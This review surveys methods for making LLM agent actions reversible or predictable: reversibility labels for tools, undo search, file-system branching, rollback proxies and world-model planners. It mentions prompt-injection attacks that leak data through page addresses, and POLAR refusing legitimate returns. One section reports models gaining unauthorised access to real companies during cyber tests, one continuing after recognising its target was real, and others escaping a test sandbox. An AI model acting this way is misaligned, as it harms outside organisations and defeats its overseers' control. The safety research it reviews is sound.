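*Learning to Undo* (2025) also argues that comparing only observations close in time can miss reversals that take longer, and that a single threshold for the whole environment has to be readjusted for each new one. Its method instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility and adds a rollback mechanism. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned reversibility classifier in an agent that asks for help. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for learning without resets that includes reversibility as one of its axes.

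### Labels for tools

Many LLM agents call tools instead of clicking buttons. A tool has a fixed name and a list of arguments, so people can label it before any agent uses it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets developers add hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These hints don't specify whether the tool's effect can be undone or how much work that would take.

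Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a default policy:

| Class | Meaning | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The tool changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A known further action compensates at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
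| R4 | Nothing can restore the earlier state or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit approval |

The class can depend on the tool's arguments, because the same database tool may read one record or delete a thousand. A tool without a label or a trusted hint counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. They could compare their labels with the developers' hints for 481 of the tools, and the hints implied a different class for 118 of these.

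It isn't clear which of the two is right more often. Sufi reviewed a sample of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system suggested, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels. Nearly all the others were stricter. In another test, the R1 label on a tool for saving changes in Git left out a condition, because the documented way of undoing the save lost the record of an unfinished merge.

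Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where a guard based on the labels would have requested approval. In 29 runs, an attack on the agent had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action. The guard would have requested approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule requiring approval before every write would have caught 18.

All 11 additional cases involved web pages that the agent only read. An agent can leak private data by putting it in the address of a page it opens. The request is a GET and changes nothing in the user's account, but nobody can take the data back. Once the agent has read any data, the guard therefore treats opening a web page as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. Under WebOperator's HTTP rule, the same action would count as safe.

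The extra caution only slightly increased the number of requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs, from 1,895 under the simple rule to 1,904. Both figures are about 1.6 per run, which some users would find annoying. Because the test used recordings, it can't show whether users would have refused the dangerous requests or what the agent would have done next.

### Searching for an undo before acting

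Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for a way to undo a tool call before the agent makes it. For every tool that changes something, a person first writes down which other tools can reverse or compensate for it, and under what conditions. The program combines these entries with the current data to build a sequence of undo steps, and gives each step a score φ:

| Relation | Score φ |
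|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the effect | *w* |
| Another tool reverses the effect if a condition holds | *w* if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| The tool has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight *w* is the person's confidence in the entry. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, a cancellation with *w* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81, so POLAR allows the booking. With a loss of 0.2, the cancellation scores 0.72 and POLAR refuses the booking. The sequence also explains the decision, but POLAR never tests it by executing it.

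Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and fell for the two that did best without POLAR. In the shop tasks, it fell for five of the six models, including GPT-OSS-120B, where it dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

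The shop tasks show what can go wrong when a system refuses irreversible actions instead of postponing them. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered items because these have effects outside the system. A return compensates for a purchase but is itself hard to undo, so POLAR prevented the agent from repairing the earlier action. The simulated customers may well have asked for these returns and exchanges.

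Even the gains in the airline tasks may have little to do with finding undo sequences. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except exact reversal, and no airline tool had an exact reversal. POLAR then refused almost every call that would change anything, and the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They point out that reward does not measure prevented harm, and nobody has checked how many of POLAR's 1,745 refusals stopped a mistake.

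## Making real actions reversible with snapshots and compensating actions

An agent that refuses a risky action avoids any harm from the action but never learns what would have happened. If the agent tries the action in a copy of the environment instead, it can observe the outcome and discard the copy if the outcome is bad.

The agent makes several copies of the environment, tries a different course of action in each, and *commits* one, making the changes in that copy real. For example, a coding agent with three ideas for fixing a bug can try each in its own copy of the project, run the tests, and keep the version that passes. A tree search can use such copies instead of resetting the environment and repeating its earlier actions.

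Snapshots work only for things the agent can copy. It can copy a folder on the user's computer, but not Booking.com. The agent can explore safely in a test copy of an online shop, but to commit the best branch it has to place the order again on the live site, where the price or stock may be different.

### Copying only what changes

Copying a large project for every branch would be slow and fill the disk. *Copy-on-write* avoids this by copying a file only when the agent changes it. A new branch starts as an empty layer on top of the original files. When the agent reads a file it hasn't changed, the system fetches the original. When the agent first writes to a file, the system copies it into the layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the system adds a marker to the layer that hides the original. To discard the branch, the system deletes the layer.

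Restoring files is not always enough, because running programs also keep data in memory. A text editor may still hold the newer version of a document after the system restores the older one, and then overwrite the restored file. To avoid this, a *process checkpoint* freezes a program and writes its memory to disk, so the program can later resume from the same point. The memory may take up several gigabytes, so an *incremental* checkpoint saves only the parts that have changed since the previous checkpoint.

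### Branching a file system

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a copy-on-write file system for Linux. BranchFS makes the original files read-only while branches exist, so the files the branches are based on don't change. A branch can have its own branches, and each commits to its parent.

The first branch to commit invalidates the others, because they started from files that are no longer current. This suits an agent when any fix that passes the tests will do. If the search is for the best result, a companion library can let all the branches finish and then commit the one with the highest score.

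Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder contained 100 files or 10,000, since BranchFS only has to create an empty layer. The cost of committing or discarding a branch depends on how much the agent has changed:

| Amount changed | Time to commit | Time to discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.32 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.51 ms | 0.37 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

Wang and Zheng estimate that an agent waits between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds for each answer from its language model, so these delays hardly matter. The slowdown in reading files matters more. BranchFS read files at 19% of the normal speed, or 82% in a mode that reads unchanged files directly. It also copies a whole file when the agent changes one line, which would be slow for a large database file. The measurements come from one machine and were taken without an agent running.

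BranchFS isolates files but not running programs. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would also isolate the programs in each branch and stop them when the branch ends, but they have not built it. The isolation of files is also incomplete. If a folder contains a link with the full path of a file outside the branch, an agent that follows the link reaches the original file and can damage it. Similar links reportedly caused the deletion of 48,000 files described earlier.

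Discarding a branch doesn't recall anything the agent has sent over the network either. Wang and Zheng suggest holding such actions back until the agent commits. That would work for an email, which the agent can write in a branch and send later, but not when the agent needs a response to choose what to do next. For example, holding back a click on a "Reserve" button doesn't show the agent whether the button opens a form or completes a booking.

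### How Planarian includes remote services

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, try to make changes to remote services reversible as well. Planarian is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent runs its local tools in a sandbox on the user's machine and sends its requests to remote services through a *proxy*, a program that inspects each request before passing it on. Planarian offers three operations:

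- *Snapshot* saves the current state of the sandbox and the remote services as a *statepoint*, to which the agent can return.
- *Rollback* returns both to an earlier statepoint.
- *Fork* starts a second sandbox from a statepoint and leaves the first one running.

The user, the agent or the program that runs the agent can request any of these. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the programs in the sandbox, checkpoints their memory, and saves the files with a copy-on-write file system. If any step fails, the statepoint is invalid.

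Planarian cannot copy a service that somebody else runs, so for the remote part it records only how many requests the agent has made so far. The proxy keeps a log of how to undo each request. During a rollback, Planarian goes backwards through the log, from the latest request to the statepoint, and sends a compensating action for each request. It then restores the files, followed by the programs.

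Before passing on a request, the proxy checks whether it can undo the request, and rejects it if not. The prototype can do this only for SQL databases. It turns each request into three steps: save the rows that are about to change, make the change, and record which rows were affected. The database carries out either all three steps or none, so a change can't go through without the information needed to undo it.

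### A restored file and an unrestored database

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to raise prices and list the changes in a local file. The shop's database, which runs on a remote server, has a kettle at €40 and a toaster at €20. The agent takes a snapshot and then makes three requests:

| Request | What the proxy keeps | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise all prices by 10%, to €44 and €22 | The old prices, €40 and €20 | Restore both prices |
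| 2. Change the kettle's price to €43.99 | The previous price, €44 | Restore that price |
| 3. Add a blender at €60 | The blender's row number | Delete that row |

After the agent writes its file, the owner explains that the price rise should have been 5% and that the shop doesn't sell blenders. If the agent restores only the sandbox, the file disappears but the database keeps all three changes. An agent that relies on the file will find no sign of the earlier rise, so it adds 5% to the current price and prices the kettle at €46.19 instead of €42.

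Planarian's rollback deletes the blender, sets the kettle to €44, and then sets the kettle to €40 and the toaster to €20. It must undo the second request before the first, because the opposite order would leave the kettle at €44. After the rollback, the file and the database match again, and raising prices by 5% gives the right results.

Compensating actions restore the database, but they can't undo everything that happened in the meantime. The new prices were live, so a customer may have bought a kettle at €43.99. If the shop's system automatically emails customers about new products, some of them have heard about the blender. Exploring in a private copy would have avoided both problems.

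Like any restoration, the repair can also erase someone else's work, such as a price that an employee changed in the meantime. Guo and colleagues therefore guarantee consistency only when nobody else changes the data the agent uses.

Similarly, a forked sandbox can't use the proxy if the remote service supports only compensation, because two branches sharing one database would read each other's prices. Some databases can create their own branches, which Planarian could use. Otherwise, an agent comparing several changes to a remote service has to try them one at a time and undo each before the next.

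### What the agent should remember

After a rollback, the agent's history no longer matches the world. It may contain the line "created the price list" when the price list no longer exists, so the agent may try to open the missing file. But if the program deletes all history after the statepoint, the agent has no record of why the last attempt failed and may repeat it.

After a rollback, Planarian keeps the history and adds a note that the rollback happened, with a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that statepoint. The agent can also see such descriptions for all its statepoints when it chooses where to return. The record of what happened next is useful because a statepoint just before a fatal mistake may look promising.

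Keeping the history has a disadvantage that Guo and colleagues do not discuss. If the agent reads a confidential file by mistake, a rollback restores the files but leaves the confidential text in the agent's context, so the agent could still repeat it in a later message.

### Planarian's overhead and the 15-fold game score

Guo and colleagues measured the overhead by recording the tool calls of agents running on GPT-5.6-luna and replaying them with and without Planarian. They also replayed the first two sets of calls with an ordinary tool that saves a full snapshot every time.

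| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks that change a remote database | 3% | Not tested |

The overhead is low partly because Planarian can take a snapshot while the agent waits for its language model. When the agent sends several database requests in a row without that wait, the snapshots delay the agent. The extra database steps made each request take about 1.3 times as long, but this added less than 0.3% to the total time because the requests were short.

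In a tree search on nine system administration tasks, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole search took only 9% longer because the snapshots overlapped with the same waiting time. A faster language model would shorten that wait, so the snapshots would slow the search more. These replays measure time, not how often an agent notices that it needs a rollback or whether it picks the right statepoint.

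The 15-fold improvement comes from the platform game Mario, where an agent could return to a statepoint after dying. Without Planarian, the agent had to start again from the game's reset state. Both agents had 100 steps, so the one with statepoints could spend more of them on parts of the level it hadn't yet passed. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, the same method made the score only 1.4 times as high.

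Rolling back accounted for only part of the gain. Taking snapshots also changes the timing of a game. An agent that couldn't roll back, but whose game still paused for snapshots, scored higher than one without snapshots and lower than one with the full system. Games are also an ideal case for rollback because nothing that happens in them affects anyone outside.

### What no rollback reaches

Some effects lie beyond both kinds of repair, however good the software is:

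- *A message that someone has read.* The reader may already have acted on it.
- *A disclosed secret.* A company can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless. It can't do the same for a patient's medical history.
- *A payment that cannot be refunded.* The agent can restore its own record of the user's balance, but the money stays with the recipient.
- *The only copy of some data.* A snapshot helps only if the agent took it before the deletion and stored it somewhere that the deletion didn't reach.
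- *Lost time.* PocketOS got its data back, but too late for Saturday's rentals.

Planarian's proxy would reject a hotel payment because it cannot undo it. This is safe, but the user doesn't get the room they asked for. Someone therefore has to decide which irreversible requests to allow, and for that the agent again relies on labels, confirmation or prediction.

### Varying the share of reversible tools

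Zhai and colleagues tested how much reversibility matters when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. They define the *reversibility ratio* of a task as

ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for the task).

A tool whose effects the agent can only compensate for lowers the ratio as much as an irreversible one does.

The agent had to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report, and each task took 12 to 15 steps. Zhai and colleagues set ρ to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 by switching tools on and off. During the task, the simulated user made a new request that conflicted with something the agent had already done. For example, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a separate language model scored the results from 1 to 5, taking into account what the agent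 had sent, booked and paid.

| How the agent handled the new request | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Undid its work back to the first conflict | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Undid nothing but followed the new request | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
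| Ignored it | 1.96 | 2.47 | 2.15 | 1.93 |

When every tool was reversible (ρ = 1), an agent that responded to the change did almost as well as one that had known about it from the start. The agent that went back to the first conflict trailed by 0.19. The gap rose to 0.77 at ρ = 0.75, which supports the main claim that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt, but then fell to 0.68 and 0.44 at lower ratios. Zhai and colleagues give the last figure as 0.87, which does not match their own scores. The agent that knew about the change from the start also did worse at low ratios, although it had nothing to undo, so the tasks themselves probably became harder.

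Zhai and colleagues recommend the method in the second row of the table. The agent looks for its earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse. It keeps everything before that action, undoes what it can from there on, and makes a new plan. Unlike Planarian, the agent also removes the later steps from its context, but here the user's new request explains why the old plan no longer works.

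Across the experiment, this method wasted an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and quality was about the same (3.07 and 3.17). The benefit of undoing anything at all is less clear. An agent that undid nothing had an average quality of 2.78 overall, but in the table it does at least as well as the recommended method at three of the four ratios. The stronger argument for going back only as far as necessary is therefore that it preserves finished work.

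The timing of the change also mattered. In another test, which used a scripted agent instead of a language model, nothing had to be undone if the change arrived before any costly action. If it arrived after the agent had taken all its costly actions, every method, including starting again, ended up with nearly the same quality.

The ratio is crude because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. Zhai and colleagues use it to derive that a run of *n* steps contains at least (1 − ρ)*n* costly actions on average, which is three when ρ = 0.75 and the run has 12 steps. But this holds only if the agent uses costly tools at least in proportion to their number, and an agent may well read eleven web pages and make one payment. The tools were also simulated, so cancellations were not tested with a real airline.

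Zhai and colleagues conclude that a company that wants agents to recover from mistakes should change the agents' tools, for example by adding a way to cancel each action or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact scores. Railway's undo window for deletions made through its API is one example of such a change.

### Where the sandbox ends

A sandbox protects only what is inside it, so an agent with a working internet connection can still do lasting damage elsewhere.

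Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during tests. The models were supposed to find hidden information in a fictional network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside partner that provided the test environments, had left it connected to the internet. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise.

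Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, the earliest from April 2026. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and notified the organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. News coverage such as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) relies on the company's own account, and no outside body had completed a review at the time of the disclosure.

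In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Within minutes, the testers could have restored their own machines to their state before the test. That would have removed any copies the model had stored there, but the organisation would still have had a breach to investigate.

An agent that believes nothing is real also has one less reason to be cautious. In a sandbox, it is supposed to try things that it shouldn't try elsewhere, which becomes dangerous if the sandbox has an opening to real systems. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped,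 but only after gaining access. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three separate incidents.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the open connection was certainly an operational mistake. The company says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A developer who lets an agent search freely in a sandbox needs the same checks. Those checks have to test the connection itself, because in these incidents both the testers and the models believed it was closed.

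Correct settings may not be enough to contain a very capable agent. The review followed a disclosure by OpenAI that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In that case, no one had left a connection open by mistake.

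## Planning with a learned world model before acting

An agent that plans with a world model can evaluate a purchase without a sandbox, because it compares the predicted outcomes of possible actions and executes only the action with the best predicted outcome.

### Model predictive control

A common procedure for this is *model predictive control* (MPC), which comes from control engineering. The agent needs a world model, a way of scoring predicted outcomes, and a planning horizon *H*, the number of steps ahead that it simulates. It then repeats five steps:

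1. Propose several candidate actions for the current page.
2. Predict the result of each candidate. If *H* is greater than 1, pick a plausible next action on the predicted page, predict its result too, and continue until the simulation is *H* steps long.
3. Score each simulated trajectory.
4. Execute the first action of the trajectory with the highest score.
5. Observe the real page and start again.

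In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the agent chooses

*a*t = argmax score(sim(*o*t, *a*)),

where sim(*o*t, *a*) is the simulated trajectory that starts with action *a* on the current page *o*t, and argmax picks the candidate *a* with the highest score. With three candidates and a horizon of 2, the world model makes six predictions for each real action.

The agent discards the rest of its plan after one action and replans, because the real page may differ from the prediction. Replanning corrects small errors well. For example, if a heating system warms a room slightly too much, the controller turns the heat down at the next step. But if the agent predicts that a button will open a form and the button places an order instead, the agent discovers the mistake only after the order has been placed.

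### WebDreamer on one page

Gu and colleagues' planner, WebDreamer, uses language models for every part of this procedure. In one of their examples, an agent in an online shop chooses among clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", and typing "Disk" into a text box.

WebDreamer gives a language model the task and the current page, samples several candidate actions, and keeps the top few. It then uses a second prompt, in a step Gu and colleagues call *self-refinement*, to have a language model remove candidates that are very unlikely to help. The model must keep at least one candidate and should also keep actions that might be useful later. In the example, all three candidates go on to the simulation.

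The world model receives a screenshot and one of the actions, and describes in words what would change. For "Electronics", it might predict that the page will show the electronics department with a list of subcategories. It doesn't have to reproduce the whole page, and its prompt doesn't include the user's goal. The example uses a horizon of 2, so a language model also generates a next action on the predicted page and describes the result. Gu and colleagues used a horizon of 1 in their main experiments, which worked best.

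WebDreamer then prompts GPT-4o to score the simulated outcome on the same scale as Koh and colleagues' value function: 1.0 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 otherwise. The prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may be unrealistic. WebDreamer averages several simulations and judgements for each action, so the final score can lie between these values. "Electronics" has the highest average, 0.8, which could come from six scores of 1.0 and four of 0.5. The agent clicks it and repeats the process on the real page that loads.

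The agent stops when it issues a "stop" action, reaches its step limit or repeats an action more than three times. The last rule prevents endless loops, but an agent that repeatedly clicked "Buy now" could place several orders before the rule stopped it.

### A score for progress with no term for harm

WebDreamer's score measures progress on the task, so a harmful outcome gets a low score only if it also counts as failing the task. In the hotel example, the user asked for a room they could cancel, so a predicted non-refundable booking should score 0. If the user had forgotten to mention cancellation, the same prediction could score 1.0.

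Even when the scoring model counts harm as failure, it can't give a score below 0, so buying the wrong kettle scores the same as clicking a link that does nothing. Suppose the agent simulates "Buy now" ten times, and nine predictions show an order for the right kettle while one shows an order for the wrong one. The average score is 0.9. Opening the product page first would let the agent check, but this is only "on the right track" and scores 0.5, so WebDreamer would press "Buy now".

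A planner could subtract a penalty for harm, much as the reversibility-aware exploration of Grinsztajn and colleagues does for changes that seem irreversible:

*a*t = argmax [score(sim(*o*t, *a*)) − λ × harm(sim(*o*t, *a*))].

Here "harm" is the estimated probability of an unwanted irreversible effect, and λ is the weight the designer gives it. With λ = 5, "Buy now" scores 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent opens the product page first. WebDreamer has no such term. Adding one would be easy, but the designer would have to choose λ, and the world model would have to predict the rare bad outcome often enough for the penalty to matter.

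Under the selection rule, the agent executes one of the candidate actions even when they all look bad and score 0. The available actions include ending the task but not asking the user a question, so the agent can't easily find out whether the user minds a non-refundable rate.

### Whether simulation adds anything to re-ranking

To test whether WebDreamer outperforms a reactive agent simply because it considers several actions, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation of each action's results and had the scoring model rate the candidates directly. This *re-ranking* did only slightly better than the reactive agent and much worse than the full version. Removing self-refinement also lowered performance, mainly because the agent then simulated irrelevant actions even when the right one was obvious.

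The ablation suggests that predicted outcomes give the scoring model useful information, but it used only the shopping tasks of VisualWebArena. In the main results, WebDreamer completed about eight more of these 114 tasks than the reactive agent, so there was only a small gain to attribute to individual components.

### Training Dreamer-7B on random actions

Calling GPT-4o for every prediction is slow and expensive, so Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B. To collect training data, they ran a program that started from addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and took random actions on the pages. It clicked most often, and was more likely to choose elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a newly opened menu. A language model supplied suitable queries for search boxes.

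The program took a screenshot before and after each action. A larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then compared the two and described the change in words. Gu and colleagues used the first screenshot, the action and the description to train Qwen2-VL-7B to predict the description. The final data set has about 3.16 million interactions from 1.25 million addresses:

| Action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 2,653,704 | 84.0% |
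| Hover | 241,234 | 7.6% |
| Type | 217,692 | 6.9% |
| Select an option | 47,617 | 1.5% |

These actions took place on live websites, so, as with Agent Q, part of the real-world trial moved from use to data collection.

After collecting their data, Gu and colleagues filtered out failed interactions, pages that blocked automated visitors, and potentially harmful data. This kept unsuitable examples out of the training set but couldn't undo the actions that produced them. Gu and colleagues describe no check that would have stopped a risky click beforehand.

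The program probably did little damage, since it presumably had no accounts or saved payment cards. But a visitor without an account can still post a comment, send a complaint or subscribe a stranger to a newsletter. If only one click in 100,000 had such an effect, the final data set would include about 27 cases. This is still experimenting on other people's websites, though a developer can reasonably prefer it to letting every user's agent experiment with a real account.

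The lack of accounts would also limit what the model could learn. A program that clicks at random without a payment card rarely, if ever, completes an order. Dreamer-7B's training data may therefore include many menus but very few one-click purchases.

Training helped on ordinary tasks. On one benchmark of live websites, WebDreamer completed 35 of 100 tasks with Dreamer-7B as its world model, compared with 31 using the same 7B model without this training and 37 using GPT-4o. On another, it completed 25 of 104 tasks with Dreamer-7B, 20 with the 7B model without this training, and 26 with GPT-4o.

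In a more direct test, Gu and colleagues checked whether a world model's predictions led the scoring function to give the right action the highest score. Dreamer-7B passed in 83% of 141 situations and GPT-4o in 81%, a difference of three situations. Ties counted as passes, so a world model that predicted the same outcome for every action would score 100%.

Further training on 25,000 interactions from each of VisualWebArena's three self-hosted sites raised the number of tasks completed from 51 to 54 out of 233.

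### Predicting only what changes

Chae and colleagues developed a similar web agent at about the same time and trained its world model in a sandbox. A language model generated 870 tasks for the sites in WebArena, and an agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted each several times, which produced about 14,000 training examples.

Chae and colleagues' main idea was to train the model to predict what an action changes on a web page, rather than the entire next page. A page in text form takes about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and most of it stays the same after a click, so a model that learns to write out the whole next page mostly copies. They used a matching algorithm to pair the elements of the old page with those of the new one, and listed which elements the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned this list into a short description, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict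 that description.

At each step, the agent samples several actions, predicts what each would change, and executes the action with the highest estimated value. Unlike WebDreamer's world model, this one also receives the user's instruction. That may help it describe the relevant changes, but could bias its predictions towards what the user wants to happen.

An ablation on 200 WebArena tasks shows how much depends on the quality of the predictions. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers:

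| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No predictions | 36 |
| Predictions by GPT-4o-mini, without training | 35 |
| Predictions of the whole next page, with training | 29 |
| Predictions of changes only, with training | 44 |

The agent did no better with predictions from the untrained model than with no predictions, and predictions of the whole page made it do worse. Simulation therefore doesn't always help, although it helped WebDreamer.

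An agent running on GPT-4o completed 16.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with the world model and 12.8% without it, taking at most five actions per task in both cases. Chae and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 29.7%. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate nearly doubled on map tasks, from 11.6% to 22.3%, but hardly changed on shopping tasks (18.8% and 19.3%), where an agent is most likely to spend the user's money. The researchers suggest that shopping pages are harder to predict because a shop has many possible search results.

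The value function has the same limitation as WebDreamer's score. Chae and colleagues trained it on recorded tasks, using the target

*t* / length of the trajectory

for the action at step *t*. The third action of a ten-step task gets 0.3 and the last gets 1. In a recorded purchase, "Place order" therefore gets the highest value of all.

In another test, the agent proposed a single action, received the predicted result and could then revise its choice. On map tasks, this raised the success rate only to 13.4%, well below the 22.3% it reached by comparing several candidates. Seeing the predicted result of one action apparently didn't help the agent work out what to do instead.

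### Predicting the next screen in Office programs

Prediction is useful even in desktop programs with an undo command, because undo doesn't cover everything and one mistake can spoil a long document. In *COMPUTER-USING WORLD MODEL*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a world model for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

The world model works in two stages. First, a model that reads images and text describes what the action will change, such as a dialog box opening or a different tab becoming active. An image-editing model then draws the next screenshot from the current one and this description, so an agent that works from screenshots can use the predicted screen just as it would a real one. In an Excel example, an agent that has to add a password to a workbook compares the predicted screens for several clicks and selects "Protect Workbook".

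Guan and colleagues trained the model on 2,876 recorded steps, each with a screenshot before and after. They trained the first stage on GPT-5's descriptions of each change, then refined it with reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that matched GPT-5's and were of similar length. GPT-5 also scored the results, and the average rose from 0.60 before training to 0.69 after both rounds.

Agents faced 339 recorded situations in a test of the model's usefulness. In each situation, the agent proposed five actions, saw a predicted screenshot for each, and chose one of the actions. The choice counted as correct only if it matched the recorded next action, including its details and whether the task was now finished.

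| Model running the agent | Without world model | With predicted screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% |

Guan and colleagues call this measure task completion, but the agents chose only one action in each situation and never carried out a whole task. Any action other than the recorded one counted as wrong, even if it was equally good. In roughly 35% of situations, the recorded action wasn't among the agent's five proposals, so even perfect predictions would not have helped.

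Adding the written description to the screenshot usually made the choice worse. GPT-4.1-mini fell to 40.9%, below its result without a world model. Guan and colleagues suspect that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other, or that the errors in both accumulated.

The test doesn't measure harm, and two features of the training data could make harmful actions hard to predict. The recorded steps all came from successful runs, which presumably contain few ruined documents. Guan and colleagues also removed steps that left the screen unchanged. Saving over an old version of a file can leave the screen almost unchanged, although it changes persistent state.

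The three world models thus have quite different sources of experience:

| World model | What it predicts | Source of the training data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-7B (Gu and colleagues) | Changes, in words | Random actions on live websites | 3.16 million |
| Chae and colleagues' model | Changes, in words | An agent pursuing tasks in a sandbox | 14,000 |
| Guan and colleagues' model | Changes in words, then a screenshot | Successful runs in Office programs | 2,876 |

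None of these sources was designed to provide examples of serious mistakes. A developer can add such examples most easily in a sandbox, by deliberately having an agent buy the wrong item or delete the wrong record.

### SafePred and the separate prediction of risk

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model mainly to predict harm. Its program, SafePred, checks the actions of an agent that operates a computer and is meant to catch dangers that don't show on the current screen. For example, an agent might get a project to run by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. Other programs then stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the system.

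Before the task, a language model turns written safety rules into a list of policies. Chen and colleagues add a general policy that every action must serve the user's goal. SafePred then handles each proposed action as follows:

1. A language model acts as the world model. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, including whether the action could be irreversible or create an obstacle. It writes the long-term prediction directly instead of simulating every step in between.
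2. The same model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
3. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent may act.
4. Otherwise, the model writes guidance that explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes a new action.

In one run, the agent was about to enter the placeholder "password" at an administrator prompt. SafePred predicted a lasting security risk, because the password could end up in logs or saved scripts. After receiving SafePred's guidance, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the password.

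The published algorithm limits the number of attempts but doesn't specify what happens if the last one fails. Stopping and asking the user would be the obvious choice.

SafePred can check several candidate actions, but in the tests the agent proposed only one at a time, so SafePred didn't compare outcomes as WebDreamer does. It approved each action or sent it back with advice, which makes the combination closer to a reactive agent with a predictive guard. The advice includes an alternative action, which may be why it worked better than the simple revision that Chae and colleagues tried.

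### SafePred's results and their cost

Chen and colleagues used two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. The 100 tasks from OS-Harm take place in desktop programs, where the danger comes either from the agent's own poor decisions or from *prompt injection*, meaning instructions an attacker has planted in something the agent reads. WASP has 84 web tasks with prompt injections. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and SafePred ran on Qwen3-Max.

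Besides the unguarded agent, the main baselines were an agent with general safety advice in its prompt, an agent with the full list of policies in its prompt, and HarmonyGuard, which checks each action against the policies and gives feedback but does not predict what will happen. "Compliance" below is the share of tasks in which a language model judged that the agent followed the policies.

| Guard | OS-Harm: compliance | OS-Harm: success | WASP: compliance | WASP: success |
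|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety advice | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| List of policies | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The two baselines that only changed the prompt made the agent safer but less successful. SafePred improved both safety and success, probably in part because the general policy about serving the user's goal lets it correct ordinary mistakes as well as dangerous ones. In one case, it objected to an action because the agent was stuck in a loop. The higher success rate is useful, but it doesn't measure how much harm SafePred prevented.

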